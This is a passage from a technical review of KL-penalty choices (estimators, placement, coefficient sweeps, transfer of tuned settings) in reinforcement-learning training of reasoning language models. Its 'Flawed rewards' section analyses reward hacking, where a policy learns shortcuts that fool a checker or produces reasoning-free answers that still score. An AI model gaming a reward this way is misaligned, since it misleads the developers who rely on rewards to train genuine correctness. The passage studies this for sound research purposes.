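where the constant λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Take a question with a one-token answer that the reference gets right 5% of the time, a reward of 1 or 0, and a β of 0.1. The first formula puts the best trade-off at an error rate of 0.09% and the second at 9.4%. A hundredfold difference in errors comes from the direction alone. Real responses have many tokens, and K3 in the loss does not then correspond to any divergence between whole responses, so the example shows only that the optimum can move a long way.

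In practice the difference can be much smaller. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on maths problems and plotted reward against divergence from the reference policy. At β = 0.001, K3 in the loss and the correct token-level gradient produced similar curves. They suggest that the policy had stayed close to the reference, where the two gradients point in almost the same direction. When they instead trained the same model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, so that the two policies began far apart, the correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence and K3 made little progress. Long reasoning runs with a weak penalty let the policy move far from the reference, and Tang and Munos expect the choice of gradient might matter there, but they did not test it.

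Zhang and colleagues compared both directions of the KL divergence, using properly weighted losses, by training Qwen3-4B on maths. In one version of their method, the model scored 59.4% on the 2024 AIME at the last step with KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ) and 45.4% with KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref). The order reversed on the 2025 AIME, where the scores were 47.0% and 52.6% respectively, so these results don't clearly favour either direction. Their reference was a recent copy of the policy, refreshed during training, which keeps the divergence small.

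### Four combinations on the same task

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct comparison in *A Comedy of Estimators*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 competition problems in the MATH training set, with responses of up to 1,024 tokens and a KL coefficient β of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 1. Training was on-policy, so the probability ratio was always 1. They computed advantages with RLOO, which subtracts the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt, and did not divide by the standard deviation.

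K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss were both stable. K3 in the reward collapsed partly or completely at every β, as its gradient would suggest. With K1 in the loss, Llama was unstable at every β except 0.1. Qwen trained normally at 0.05, with results much like those of a run without a penalty, but became unstable at 1. K1 in the loss adds zero-mean noise to the gradient, and a larger β amplifies that noise without constraining the policy any further, which fits the Qwen result better than the Llama one. K3 in the reward and K1 in the loss also did badly in a smaller test on predicting the behaviour of code, and again with out-of-date rollouts.

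Between the two stable options, K1 in the reward came out ahead at β = 0.05. These are relative gains over K3 in the loss, not percentage points:

| Model | Two maths test sets | College physics, chemistry and biology |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +6.21% | +19.06% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | +15.94% | +3.65% |

Both models improved in both columns, with scores averaged over three random seeds. But Qwen gained most outside the training domain and Llama gained most inside it, so the result does not show that a correct gradient particularly helps generalisation. Comparing the two versions at equal β is also a problem, because the same β does not restrain the policy equally in both. Shah and colleagues measured KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ) during the Qwen runs and found it lower with K3 in the loss, which is the version that minimises it. They also found lower entropy with K1 in the reward, and conclude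 that neither measurement explains the difference in scores. Tang and Munos's comparison is fairer because it matches divergence. It found almost no difference, but it covers training reward and not performance on other subjects.

A follow-up test by Shah and colleagues, on Qwen at β = 0.1, strengthens the case for the gradient explanation. K3 gives a biased gradient when used in only the reward or only the loss, but the biases cancel when it is used in both, by the same algebra as in DeepSeek's correction. K3 had ruined training when used in the reward alone, but in both places it trained well and had the best scores outside maths. K1 in the reward was best on maths, and both setups beat K3 in the loss alone.

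K3 in the loss can also be unstable. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) applied the estimators to diffusion language models, which do not generate text strictly from left to right, and treated each response as a unit. K3 produced gradient spikes, K1 failed to control the drift, and K2 stayed stable. The spikes probably came from applying K3 to whole responses, because K3 contains u, which over a whole response is the exponential of a summed log-ratio. If a response's log-probability is 10 nats lower under the current policy than under the reference, u is about 22,000.

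### The penalty grows with length in the reward

The placement also determines how a token's penalty relates to the rest of the response. In the reward, the trainer adds up the log-ratios of all the tokens and subtracts β times the total from the score. Suppose K1 averages 0.001 nats per token and β is 0.05:

| Response length | Summed K1 | Cost in the reward | Average cost per token in the loss |
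|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 1 nat | 0.05 | 0.00005 |
| 10,000 tokens | 10 nats | 0.5 | 0.00005 |

If a correct answer earns 1 point, the penalty subtracts 0.05 from the short response's reward and 0.5 from the long one's. The trainer then subtracts a baseline, which cancels the penalty if all the responses to a prompt have the same length and have drifted equally. But if one correct response has 1,000 tokens and another has 10,000, a gap of 0.45 remains, and training favours the shorter one. A β that worked for Shah and colleagues' responses of at most 1,024 tokens could therefore act as a strong length penalty on a model whose responses are ten times as long.

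When the KL penalty is in the loss, each token carries only its own penalty. This avoids the dependence on length but omits part of the true gradient, because an early token affects which tokens come later and how far they diverge. For the divergence between whole responses, the correct weight for token t is the sum of the log-ratios from t to the end, since a token cannot affect what came before it. DeepSeek's corrected K3 and K2 both weight a token correctly for its own divergence but leave out the log-ratios of later tokens.

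Restoring the missing part has had mixed results. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, compute the usual GRPO advantage from correctness alone, then subtract β times the sum of K1 over the current and later tokens. Averaged over six maths benchmarks, their pass@16 scores compare with K3 in the loss as follows:

| Model | K3 in the loss | With later tokens |
|---|---|---|
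| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 50.9 | 52.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 68.3 | 66.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | 61.8 | 72.6 |

The largest model gained almost 11 points, but the middle one lost nearly two. When both were trained with K3 in the loss, the 4-billion-parameter model outscored the 30-billion-parameter one. This suggests that something went wrong in the large model's baseline run, so its gain may overstate the benefit of the change.

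### Dividing by the standard deviation

GRPO divides advantages by the group's standard deviation, so a correct response has an advantage of √((1 − p) / p) when a fraction p of the group is correct. This advantage is 1 at a success rate of 50% and about 4.4 at 5%. A separate KL term in the loss is not divided by the standard deviation, so the penalty's strength relative to the reward varies between prompts.

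The same KL coefficient β has less relative weight in GRPO, which divides advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards, than in a trainer that only subtracts the mean. For rewards of 0 and 1, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the model's success rate on the prompt. Dividing by it multiplies the reward's part of the gradient by 2 at p = 0.5 and by 4.6 at p = 0.05 or 0.95. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) describes this as extra weight on the easiest and hardest prompts. On a prompt the model solves half the time, a β of 0.04 in GRPO has the same relative weight as a β of 0.02 without the division. On a prompt it solves one time in 20, the equivalent is about 0.009. During training, the penalty's relative weight more than doubles as a prompt's success rate climbs from 5% to 50%, then falls again as the rate approaches 100%.

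*Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) derives a related result from the optimal policy. When β is large, the divergence between the initial policy and the optimum is about 1/(2β²) with division and p(1 − p)/(2β²) without. The policy can therefore move roughly the same amount on every prompt when rewards are divided, but moves most on prompts of medium difficulty when they are not. The approximation breaks down at the small values of β that reasoning recipes use, so it indicates the direction of the effect but not its size.

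If the KL penalty is in the reward, GRPO also divides it by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose all 16 responses to a prompt are correct. Without the penalty, their rewards are identical and GRPO learns nothing from them. With the penalty, their rewards differ slightly, and dividing by the tiny standard deviation scales these differences up to the size of ordinary advantages. β cancels out because it multiplies both the differences and their standard deviation. Unless the code adds a constant to the denominator, β values of 0.05 and 0.0005 produce identical updates from this group, and these updates push the model toward the reference as strongly as ordinary updates push it toward correct answers.

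This could explain an apparent conflict between studies. Yao and colleagues put the summed K1 in the reward before GRPO's normalisation, and training collapsed on all three Qwen3 models. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) saw the same collapse in *KDRL* with a β of 0.002 and a stronger teacher model as the reference, while K2 in the loss was stable. K1 in the reward worked best in Shah and colleagues' runs, which used RLOO, and RLOO does not divide by the standard deviation. Yao and colleagues predicted the collapse for a similar reason. The division makes GRPO maximise 2 arcsin √p instead of the success rate p, so a KL term inside the reward no longer acts as a separate penalty. The recommendation to put K1 in the reward should therefore carry the condition that the advantages are not divided by the standard deviation.

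*What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) shows that GRPO recovers the textbook objective if it penalises KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) and does not divide advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Fixing the estimator makes only the first change. *DeepSeek-V3.2* makes both changes at the level of single tokens. Its advantages are the reward minus the group mean, without the division.

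### Which reported values of β can be compared?

Two values of β are comparable only if the runs use the same KL estimator, apply the penalty in the same place (the reward or the loss), treat advantages the same way, and have the same reward range. For example, if advantages aren't divided by their standard deviation, changing the rewards from 0 and 1 to −1 and 1 doubles the reward's part of the gradient and halves the relative weight of β. The runs must also use the same reference policy and refresh it equally often. If the penalty is in the reward, typical response length must match too. Runs within one sweep normally meet these conditions, so a sweep is more informative than a list of published recipes.

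DeepSeek's published coefficients are nearly comparable, but not fully. *DeepSeekMath* and *DeepSeek-R1* both put the K3 estimator in the loss and divide advantages by the group's standard deviation, but R1-Zero's training regularly replaces the reference model, which shrinks the divergence that β multiplies. The drop in β from 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* to 0.001 in *DeepSeek-R1* therefore does not make the penalty exactly 40 times weaker. Any coefficient for DeepSeek-V3.2 would be on a third scale, because both the estimator and the advantage calculation changed.

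Two implementations can use the same β and still apply different penalties. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, open-instruct, the Allen Institute's training library, uses a β of 0.05 directly in the loss. Shah and colleagues' best-known comparison also uses a β of 0.05, but its better run subtracts the summed penalty from the reward. The popular libraries verl and SkyRL set the penalty's placement and its estimator with separate options, so a reported β doesn't define the penalty unless both settings are reported too.

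Setting β to zero removes the KL penalty in every implementation. But when K1 is used in the loss and training is on-policy, a positive β also has almost no effect on average, whatever its value. A finding that the penalty "made no difference" in such a run is therefore not evidence about whether KL penalties matter.

Runs that differ in these respects are better compared by the divergence they reach than by β. In the earliest work on training language models from human preferences, the researchers chose a target divergence, and a controller raised or lowered β to stay near it. Divergences are still comparable only if they are measured in the same direction, against the same kind of reference and in the same unit. For a 10,000-token answer, for example, 0.001 nats per token is the same divergence as 10 nats per response.

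## What does the KL coefficient change, and can it be zero?

The KL coefficient can be zero when the reward is reliable and the rollouts are fresh, and most recent recipes set it to zero. A small positive value has helped in some runs with stale rollouts, and in one run that otherwise lost its entropy early. At the values reasoning recipes use, mostly below 0.05, the penalty hardly limits the accuracy the policy can eventually reach. It mainly affects how fast the policy moves and how much it changes in ways the reward does not measure.

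### The exact optimum

If a policy could take any form and train to completion, the KL-penalised objective would have a known best solution. The objective is

J(π) = average reward − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The solution is Tang and Munos's formula for this direction of the divergence, π* = π_ref exp(reward / β) / Z, where the constant Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging the objective shows why:

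J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the optimum.

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, works out the optimum's success rate p when a correct response earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. If the reference succeeds with probability p₀, then

p / (1 − p) = e^(1/β) × p₀ / (1 − p₀).

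The penalty thus fixes the factor by which training can multiply the odds of success:

| Reference success rate | β = 1 | β = 0.3 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β that gives 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | 97% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 0.46 |
| 10% | 23% | 76% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 0.23 |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.7% | 96% | over 99.9% | 0.11 |
| 1 in a million | almost 0 | almost 0 | 2.2% | 99.8% | 0.06 |

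At β = 0.05, even a prompt that the reference model solves once in a million tries would end up with a 99.8% success rate. Smaller values put almost no limit on the final success rate. Dymetman also objects that β is hard to interpret, because the value that produces a 90% success rate depends heavily on the starting rate. He suggests choosing a target success rate and calculating β from it. For all four prompts in the table, a 90% target gives a larger β than nearly all the published reasoning recipes use.

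The table assumes a penalty with the correct gradient. With K3 in the loss, the optimum for a one-token answer has an error rate slightly below β.

A KL penalty also slows training, but only slightly if the policy moves along the most direct route from the reference to the optimum. On that route, when a prompt's success rate has risen from 10% to 90%, a β of 0.04 cancels 18% of the reward's push towards higher accuracy, and a β of 0.001 cancels 0.4%.

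Real policies end up further from the reference than the optimal policy. For a prompt with a 10% success rate, the optimum is at most 2.3 nats (−ln 0.1) from the reference, but a policy that has drifted by 0.001 nats per token is 10 nats away over a 10,000-token response. The penalty applies to all of that drift, including wording changes that don't affect correctness, which is probably why moderate values of β can hurt more in practice than the formula suggests.

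### When every response scores the same

A KL penalty that is too weak to limit how far the policy finally moves on one prompt can still be the only term that affects it on another. If all the responses to a prompt earn the same reward, every GRPO advantage is zero and the clipped term disappears. This leaves only −β KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref), which pulls the policy back towards the reference. The closed-form optimum is also the reference policy in this case, whatever the value of β, because equal rewards multiply the reference probability of every response by the same factor.

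This happens on prompts that the policy never solves and on those it has mastered. With 16 responses per prompt, a policy that succeeds 95% of the time gets all 16 right in 44% of groups, and one that succeeds 99% of the time does so in 85%. In those groups, the KL penalty pulls the policy back towards a reference model that may have solved the same prompt only 10% of the time. When a group includes a wrong answer, the advantages are nonzero again and the reward pushes the policy the other way. The two effects can balance on average, but many updates partly undo what the policy has learned.

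Uniform groups can make up most of the data. In *RETOOLSQL*, Kakkar, Dhir and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions by writing database queries. At each training step for their 31-billion-parameter model, typically only 1 to 15 of the 192 groups of 16 responses contained both queries that gave the right result and queries that did not, so at least 92% of the groups were uniform.

Their trainer discards uniform groups before the update, as DAPO does. These groups provide no reward signal, but discarding them also removes the KL penalty on their prompts. The same β therefore exerts less total pull on the policy when the trainer filters groups. Lowering β late in training, when the policy has mastered more prompts, has a similar effect.

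### Sweeps and schedules

Few studies have directly compared values of the KL coefficient β, and those that have differ in almost everything else. The earliest of these, *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning* (Havrilla, Du and colleagues, 2024), is now mainly of historical interest. It trained Llama-2 models with PPO on school-level maths and found a KL penalty of 0.05 critical. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested a penalty on models that learn to program without test cases. Xu and colleagues also varied β, but their reference model was a stronger teacher, so a larger β made the trained model imitate the teacher more closely.

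| Study | Model and task | Placement | β compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lian | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, Countdown | loss | several, up to 0.04 | 0.0075 and 0.01 best, 0.04 much worse |
| Shah and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, maths | K1 in reward or K3 in loss | 0.05, 0.1, 0.3, 1 | lower values better |
| Shah and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Instruct, predicting code behaviour | reward or loss | 0, 0.1 | 0 best |
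| Shah and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Instruct, Countdown, stale rollouts | reward or loss | 0, 0.005 | 0.005 stable with K1 in reward or K3 in loss, 0 unstable |
| Kakkar and colleagues | Gemma 4 E4B, database queries | loss | 0, or 0.005 falling to 0 | falling schedule 2.09 points better |
| Jin, Zhao and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, code without tests | not stated | 0, 0.005 | decline with both, mixed final scores |
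| Xu and colleagues | 1.5B model, maths, teacher as reference | K2 in loss | 0.001, 0.002, 0.005, or 0.005 falling to 0.001 | falling schedule best |
| Havrilla and colleagues | Llama-2 7B and 13B, school maths | not stated | 0.05 | prevented collapse |

Large KL coefficients reduced accuracy in the sweeps. Lian found that lowering the coefficient below 0.0075 increased the gradients but did not improve accuracy, while 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, held the model back significantly. This is the clearest sign that the best value is above zero, but it comes from a small model on a single arithmetic puzzle. Shah and colleagues' maths sweep begins at 0.05, fifty times DeepSeek-R1's coefficient of 0.001, so it shows that strong penalties reduce accuracy but not whether a penalty as weak as DeepSeek-R1's does.

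Havrilla and colleagues reported that their models collapsed after a little over a hundred updates without the KL penalty. Earlier work on dialogue had found little need for a penalty, and Havrilla and colleagues attributed the difference to the unnatural text of their maths data, which mixed broken sentences with calculations inside special tags. If they were right, maths should need a penalty more than most tasks do, but later developers dropped it when training on maths. Newer base models are trained on far more worked mathematics, and the algorithms have also changed, so the 2024 result is weak evidence about current models.

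Kakkar and colleagues' schedule sets β to 0.005 for the first 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40 and zero after that. With no penalty, the smaller Gemma model's entropy collapsed within 40 steps and its accuracy stalled. With the schedule, entropy fell from 0.40 to 0.20 instead of 0.10, and the model kept improving past step 100. Reinforcement learning with the schedule raised its accuracy by 3.33 points, so the 2.09-point advantage over using no penalty is most of the gain.

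That advantage is 32 of the 1,534 test questions, in a comparison of two runs. Kakkar and colleagues did not try a constant 0.005 or 0.001, so the result favours some early penalty over none but does not show that the decay matters. Xu and colleagues compared a decay with constant values, and their average over six maths benchmarks rose from 56.8 with a constant 0.002 to 57.2 with the decay. The gain is small, and the reasons a teacher is most useful early in training do not apply to a copy of the starting model.

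### The case for zero

Dropping the penalty saves memory and compute. A 32-billion-parameter reference policy takes up about 64 GB in a 16-bit format, and the trainer must run it over every rollout to get its probabilities. *DAPO* adds the argument that a model has to move far from its starting point to learn long reasoning.

The closed form weakens that second argument, at least for small β. Reaching perfect accuracy on a prompt requires a divergence of only −log p₀, or 13.8 nats for a prompt that the reference solves once in a million tries. At β = 0.001, the KL penalty for this divergence is 0.014, compared with a reward of 1. If a prompt is harder than that, the policy will almost never sample a correct answer, and removing the penalty will not help it find one.

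The best policy in the formula, however, is the reference with its wrong answers removed. A network cannot produce that distribution exactly, because it would have to predict at the first token which line of reasoning will succeed. It can instead learn general habits, such as checking each step, that change many tokens on every problem. If these habits shift a 10,000-token response by 0.01 nats per token, the divergence is 100 nats. The penalty would then be 4 at β = 0.04, which is more than the reward for a correct answer, but only 0.1 at β = 0.001. *DAPO*'s argument is therefore a good reason to abandon 0.04 for long responses, but a weak reason to go from 0.001 to zero.

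A KL coefficient of zero has been safe in at least some experiments with a reliable reward. Jin, Zhao and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO, real test cases and no KL penalty. After 100 steps, its responses still averaged about 5,300 tokens and its entropy had barely fallen. The model stayed stable even with three passes over each batch of rollouts, which makes the data more off-policy, and it reached 17.7% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 15.4% for one pass.

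Lian found that removing the penalty did hurt DAPO when it sampled only two responses per prompt. That run had large gradients, short responses and poor accuracy. Two responses give a very noisy estimate of the average reward, and the penalty had been limiting the damage from that noise. Larger groups gave better accuracy in the same experiments, so using them addresses noisy advantages more directly than raising β.

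### Stale rollouts and long runs

The best recent evidence for keeping a penalty comes from asynchronous training, in which the policy learns from rollouts generated by older versions of itself. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on Countdown for up to 350 steps, allowing rollouts to lag by up to 5, 10 or 20 updates. They used Dr. GRPO, which does not divide advantages by the standard deviation. Training was unstable without a penalty, but a β of 0.005 kept it stable with either the K1 estimator in the reward or the K3 estimator in the loss. The same held for Qwen2.5-7B on maths with a lag of up to 10 updates.

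At a coefficient of 0.005, the KL penalty is far too weak to limit the final success rate, so it must have helped during training. It applies to every token, including those whose clipped term has no gradient, so it can bring back probabilities that updates on stale data have pushed too far. Neither K1 in the loss nor K3 in the reward helped, which suggests that the benefit came from a well-behaved gradient towards the reference.

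Asynchronous training does not always need the KL penalty. Mistral and the Allen Institute both generate rollouts while training and set β to zero, although their rollouts may be fresher than those in the test. Shah and colleagues did not compare the penalty with other remedies for stale data, such as blocking updates to tokens whose probability has already fallen sharply.

The other main argument for a KL penalty comes from long training runs. Nvidia's *ProRL* (2025), a method for prolonged reinforcement learning, keeps the penalty and periodically resets the reference policy to a recent copy of the model. By the closed form, if training reaches the optimum before each reset, each stretch of training multiplies the odds of success by e^(1/β). At β = 1, a prompt's success rate rises from 10% to 23%, 45%, 69%, 86% and then 94% over five stretches, which is the same final rate as one stretch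 at β = 0.2.

A penalty with regular resets therefore limits how fast the policy moves over hundreds of steps, so the success of a long run with resets is not evidence that a model needs to stay close to its starting point. Shah and colleagues cite earlier work for the claim that regular resets can close the performance gap between training with and without a penalty.

### Flawed rewards

Developers originally used KL penalties with reward models trained on human preferences. A policy can learn to exploit these reward models. A checker for maths or code is harder to exploit, but it can still accept a bad response. How much the penalty helps depends on how the bad response scores.

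Suppose the reference policy solves a problem properly 10% of the time and uses a shortcut that fools the checker 0.01% of the time. If both earn a reward of 1, the optimal policy multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, so proper solutions remain a thousand times as common as shortcuts for any positive β. When β is zero, both score equally under the objective, and training may settle on either.

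If the shortcut gets a slightly higher reward, say 1.1 instead of 1 because it is shorter, its odds against a proper solution are multiplied by e^(0.1/β). At β = 0.1 this factor is 2.7, and the shortcut stays rare. At β = 0.01 it is about 22,000, and shortcuts outnumber proper solutions by 22 to 1. A small penalty can therefore favour normal behaviour when rewards are equal, but it can't outweigh even a modest error in the reward.

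In Lian's GRPO runs, lower values of β led to shorter answers, some of which contained no reasoning but still earned a positive reward. Lian attributes this to GRPO's averaging within each response, which favours short answers, and found that giving more weight to the formatting reward countered it. Changing the reward this way has the advantage of not limiting learning on everything else.

Jin, Zhao and colleagues tested a more extreme case, in which the reward measured only the model's confidence in its own output. They used four versions of this reward and scored the models on LiveCodeBench. Responses averaged about 7,300 tokens early in training.

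| Reward | β = 0, best → final accuracy | Final length | β = 0.005, best → final accuracy | Final length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from a uniform distribution | 15.2 → 9.3% | 607 | 15.0 → 13.0% | 1,460 |
| Low entropy at each token | 16.6 → 13.9% | 8,100 | 16.0 → 12.7% | 1,038 |
| High probability of the response | 15.1 → 13.9% | 8,000 | 15.3 → 14.2% | 1,170 |
| Gap between the two likeliest tokens | 15.0 → 13.3% | 8,180 | 15.9 → 14.1% | 1,170 |

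Accuracy fell from its peak in all eight runs. The final score was higher with the penalty for three of the rewards and lower for the fourth. The comparison in the first row is unfair because the run with the penalty stopped at step 80, while the one without it continued to step 200. Jin, Zhao and colleagues conclude that for three of the rewards, the penalty changed the type of collapse from very long responses to short ones. But in their main experiments, all four rewards produced short responses of 731 to 1,049 tokens by step 100 without the penalty, so some of the difference may depend on when they measured.

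The closed form explains why a penalty of this size could not keep the runs from deteriorating. If the reward favors confidence, the optimum is an overconfident policy, and a small β lets the model get very close to it. The penalty can allow more time to stop training at the peak, which came between steps 30 and 70 in most of these runs.

### Does the penalty preserve diversity?

A reward of 0 or 1 gives the same score to a policy that always repeats one memorised solution and to a policy that uses every correct solution it knows. Dymetman shows that a KL penalty breaks this tie. As β approaches zero, the optimal policy approaches the reference policy with its wrong answers removed and its correct answers kept in their original proportions. So in theory, a tiny penalty is better for diversity than no penalty.

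Dymetman goes on to argue that this protection fails for real networks, which cannot represent the ideal policy exactly and have to settle for a compromise. Between two imperfect policies, the objective prefers the more accurate one whenever

gain in accuracy > β × extra divergence from the reference.

One of Dymetman's examples compares two policies on a problem with five possible responses, three of them correct. The first policy is right 93% of the time and keeps the correct responses in the same proportions as the reference policy. The second is right 98% of the time but gives the same response 88% of the time. Their divergences from the reference are 0.44 and 1.22 nats, so the repetitive policy scores higher on the objective at any β below about 0.064. At β = 0.001, one percentage point of accuracy offsets 10 nats of divergence.

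A second example comes from training a model to write three tokens from a vocabulary of three. A response is correct if its first and last tokens match, so nine responses are correct. Each token can depend only on the one before it, so the last token cannot depend directly on the first. At β = 0.2, the trained policy put 97% of its probability on the three correct responses that repeat one token throughout, and at β = 0.1 it put 97% on a single correct response.

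The objective explains the first part of this collapse but not the second. In such a model the middle token has to determine the last one, so a policy that is always correct can use at most three different responses and must drop the other six. A policy that copies its first token twice is also always correct, and it stays closer to the reference than a policy with only one response, so it scores higher at every positive β. The optimiser must have got stuck before reaching it.

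Dymetman reports the same kind of failure in a model that could represent the ideal policy. At small β, the strong push towards accuracy made the model collapse onto a single answer early in training. Starting from a solution trained with a larger β reduced the collapse substantially, and a schedule that lowers β during training does much the same. Kakkar and colleagues' schedule slowed the loss of entropy in a real language model, although their test can't show whether this was the reason.

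Dymetman describes the argument about small β as a qualitative prediction that is not guaranteed to hold for real networks. If it is right, a constant β of 0.001 would do little to keep a reasoning model's solutions varied. A much larger constant value would do more, but values of 0.05 and above reduced accuracy in Shah and colleagues' sweep.

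## Do tuned values carry over to other tasks and models?

A clipping range or KL coefficient tuned on one task is a reasonable first guess for another, but few published experiments measure the accuracy lost by reusing it. Developers have used DAPO's clipping limits with little or no KL penalty for database queries, circuit design and multi-turn interaction, usually without trying other values. When researchers tried other values, the best upper clipping limit differed between two sizes of the same model, and raising that limit on very hard problems made entropy grow uncontrollably.

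### Skills and settings

A setting transfers if the ε or β that worked best for training on one task also works well for training on another. "Transfer" can also mean that a model trained on one task gets better at another, but such improvement is weak evidence about whether settings transfer.

Köksal and Alatan (2025), in *Few-Shot Vision-Language Reasoning for Satellite Imagery via Verifiable Rewards*, report an extreme case of skill transfer. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model to locate an object in a single satellite image. Its average accuracy at classifying whole scenes rose from 48.8% to 76.8%, while its object-location score fell from 9.5% to 8.5%. Jin, Zhao and colleagues saw a milder effect when they trained a model only on programming. Its majority-vote accuracy on the 2024 AIME math exam rose from 76.7% to 80.0% between steps 80 and 105, a gain of one problem out of 30.

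Neither result shows which β is best for training on scene classification or maths. Researchers would have to train on each task with several values of β to find out.

### The cost of sharing a setting

Let S(h, k) be the score after training on task k with setting h, and let K be the number of tasks. The transfer cost is the gap between tuning every task separately and using the best single setting for all of them:

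C = (1/K) Σₖ maxₕ S(h, k) − maxₕ (1/K) Σₖ S(h, k)

Here is an invented example with three settings and two tasks:

| Setting | Task A | Task B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60 | 50 | 55 |
| Y | 64 | 49 | 56.5 |
| Z | 58 | 55 | 56.5 |
| Best for each task | 64 | 55 | 59.5 |

Tuning each task separately gives an average score of 59.5, 3 points higher than the 56.5 from the best shared setting. Copying a setting to another task without checking it can lower the score more. A team that tunes on task A and uses Y on task B scores 49 there, 6 points less than with Z.

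Noise exaggerates how many points are lost by using one setting for every task instead of tuning each task separately. Suppose 15 settings are equally good on three tasks, and a team trains each setting three times per task, with a standard deviation of 1 point between runs. On each task, the highest-scoring setting will appear about 1 point better than it is. The setting with the highest average across all three tasks will appear only about 0.6 points better than it is, because its score averages nine runs. The measured loss from sharing a setting is then about 0.4 points, when the true loss is zero.

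### Evidence from games and control tasks

Researchers have studied this problem in other kinds of reinforcement learning. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) used 250 runs for every combination of algorithm, setting and environment. No single step size for DQN, an algorithm best known for learning video games, worked well on more than half of the environments. DQN did well in some environments at step sizes where it did badly in others. Yet on three classic test problems, Acrobot, Cartpole and Mountain Car, it worked across such a wide range of step sizes that a shared value would have seemed safe.

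The choice of tasks can hide a drop in performance when tuned values are reused on a different task. Many studies of reasoning models have this weakness because they train on one set of maths problems and average over several maths benchmarks. Agreement between those benchmarks is weak evidence that the same values would suit training on code.

When tuned settings transfer poorly, this can also change which method looks best. *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (Adkins, Bowling and White, 2024) compared common ways of adding normalisation to PPO, and its results suggest that some apparent improvements come from a greater reliance on tuning. Suppose a new method has the scores in the table above and an older one scores 58 on both tasks with its default setting. The new method is 1.5 points better if its developers tune it for each task, but 1.5 points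 worse if they use one setting for both.

The settings that need tuning can change too. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) found that most algorithms were sensitive mainly to one to three settings, but those settings often differed between datasets. The learning rate mattered most for every algorithm on 54 Atari games, but the most important setting was less consistent across 57 continuous-control environments. The study measures sensitivity by the rank correlation between a setting and the score, which could miss the importance of the clipping range ε. If scores rise until ε reaches 0.25 and then fall, the correlation can be near zero even when ε strongly affects the score.

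### KL penalties in different domains

None of the reasoning-model studies below reports enough scores to calculate how much performance is lost when ε or β is tuned on one task and reused on another. That calculation requires training with the same set of values on at least two tasks, with repeated runs. Most of the studies compare two or three values on one task, or use one value throughout.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* has the clearest statement that different domains benefit from different strengths of KL penalty (β). It reports that a weak penalty or none can improve performance in some domains, such as mathematics, but gives no coefficients or scores, so the size of the effect is unknown.

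DeepSeek's training process makes separate settings practical because it starts with specialist models for six domains: mathematics, programming, logical reasoning, general agent tasks, agentic coding and agentic search. DeepSeek used these specialists to generate training data for one final model, then trained that model with reinforcement learning on a mixture of tasks. In a mixed run, a trainer can still use a different β for each prompt, but all the prompts update the same parameters, so a strong penalty on one domain may limit changes that another domain needs.

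Differences in the reward could explain why some domains benefit from a stronger KL penalty. DeepSeek used rule-based rewards for reasoning and agent tasks, but for general tasks it used a model that graded responses against a separate rubric for each prompt. A model grader is usually easier to exploit than rules, so a stronger penalty could help more on general tasks. DeepSeek does not say which domains needed the strongest penalties, so this explanation is untested.

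Köksal and Alatan tested whether a weak penalty also suits satellite images. They compared 0.001, the value in earlier work on text-only maths, with 0.04, the original default in their GRPO code:

| Test | β = 0.001 | β = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying scenes | 56.3 | 53.9 |
| Answering questions about images | 65.8 | 63.6 |
| Locating objects | 31.4 | 30.7 |
| General knowledge of remote sensing | 57.2 | 57.8 |

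The lower β was better on three tests and slightly worse on the fourth. Choosing β separately for each test would raise the average by only 0.15 points. This difference doesn't show how much performance would drop if β were carried over to a different training task, because both models trained on the same mixture of classification and question answering.

The comparison also seems to contain an error. Köksal and Alatan say both models were trained on 16 examples, but the scores for β = 0.001 are identical to those of their 8-example model elsewhere in the paper. Their main results for the 16-example model are 57.4, 64.2, 31.8 and 58.1. With those scores, β = 0.001 would be ahead on all four tests, although by less than a point on two.

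The run at 0.04 was also unstable. For about 200 steps, the model wrote very long, often nonsensical responses, which severely slowed training. This is surprising because a stronger penalty should keep responses closer to the reference model's. One possible cause is that the K3 estimator produces very large gradients for tokens that have become rare, and a larger β scales up those gradients.

A weaker KL penalty made results worse in *Where to Look* (2026), which tests whether models can explore a scene to reach a target viewpoint. The model had a success rate of 24.8% after supervised fine-tuning. Single-turn GRPO then reduced it to 15.0% with a β of 0.05 and to 9.4% with a β of 0.01. The model's error rate in judging when to stop rose from 2.4% to 10.9% with a β of 0.05 and to 23.5% with a β of 0.01.

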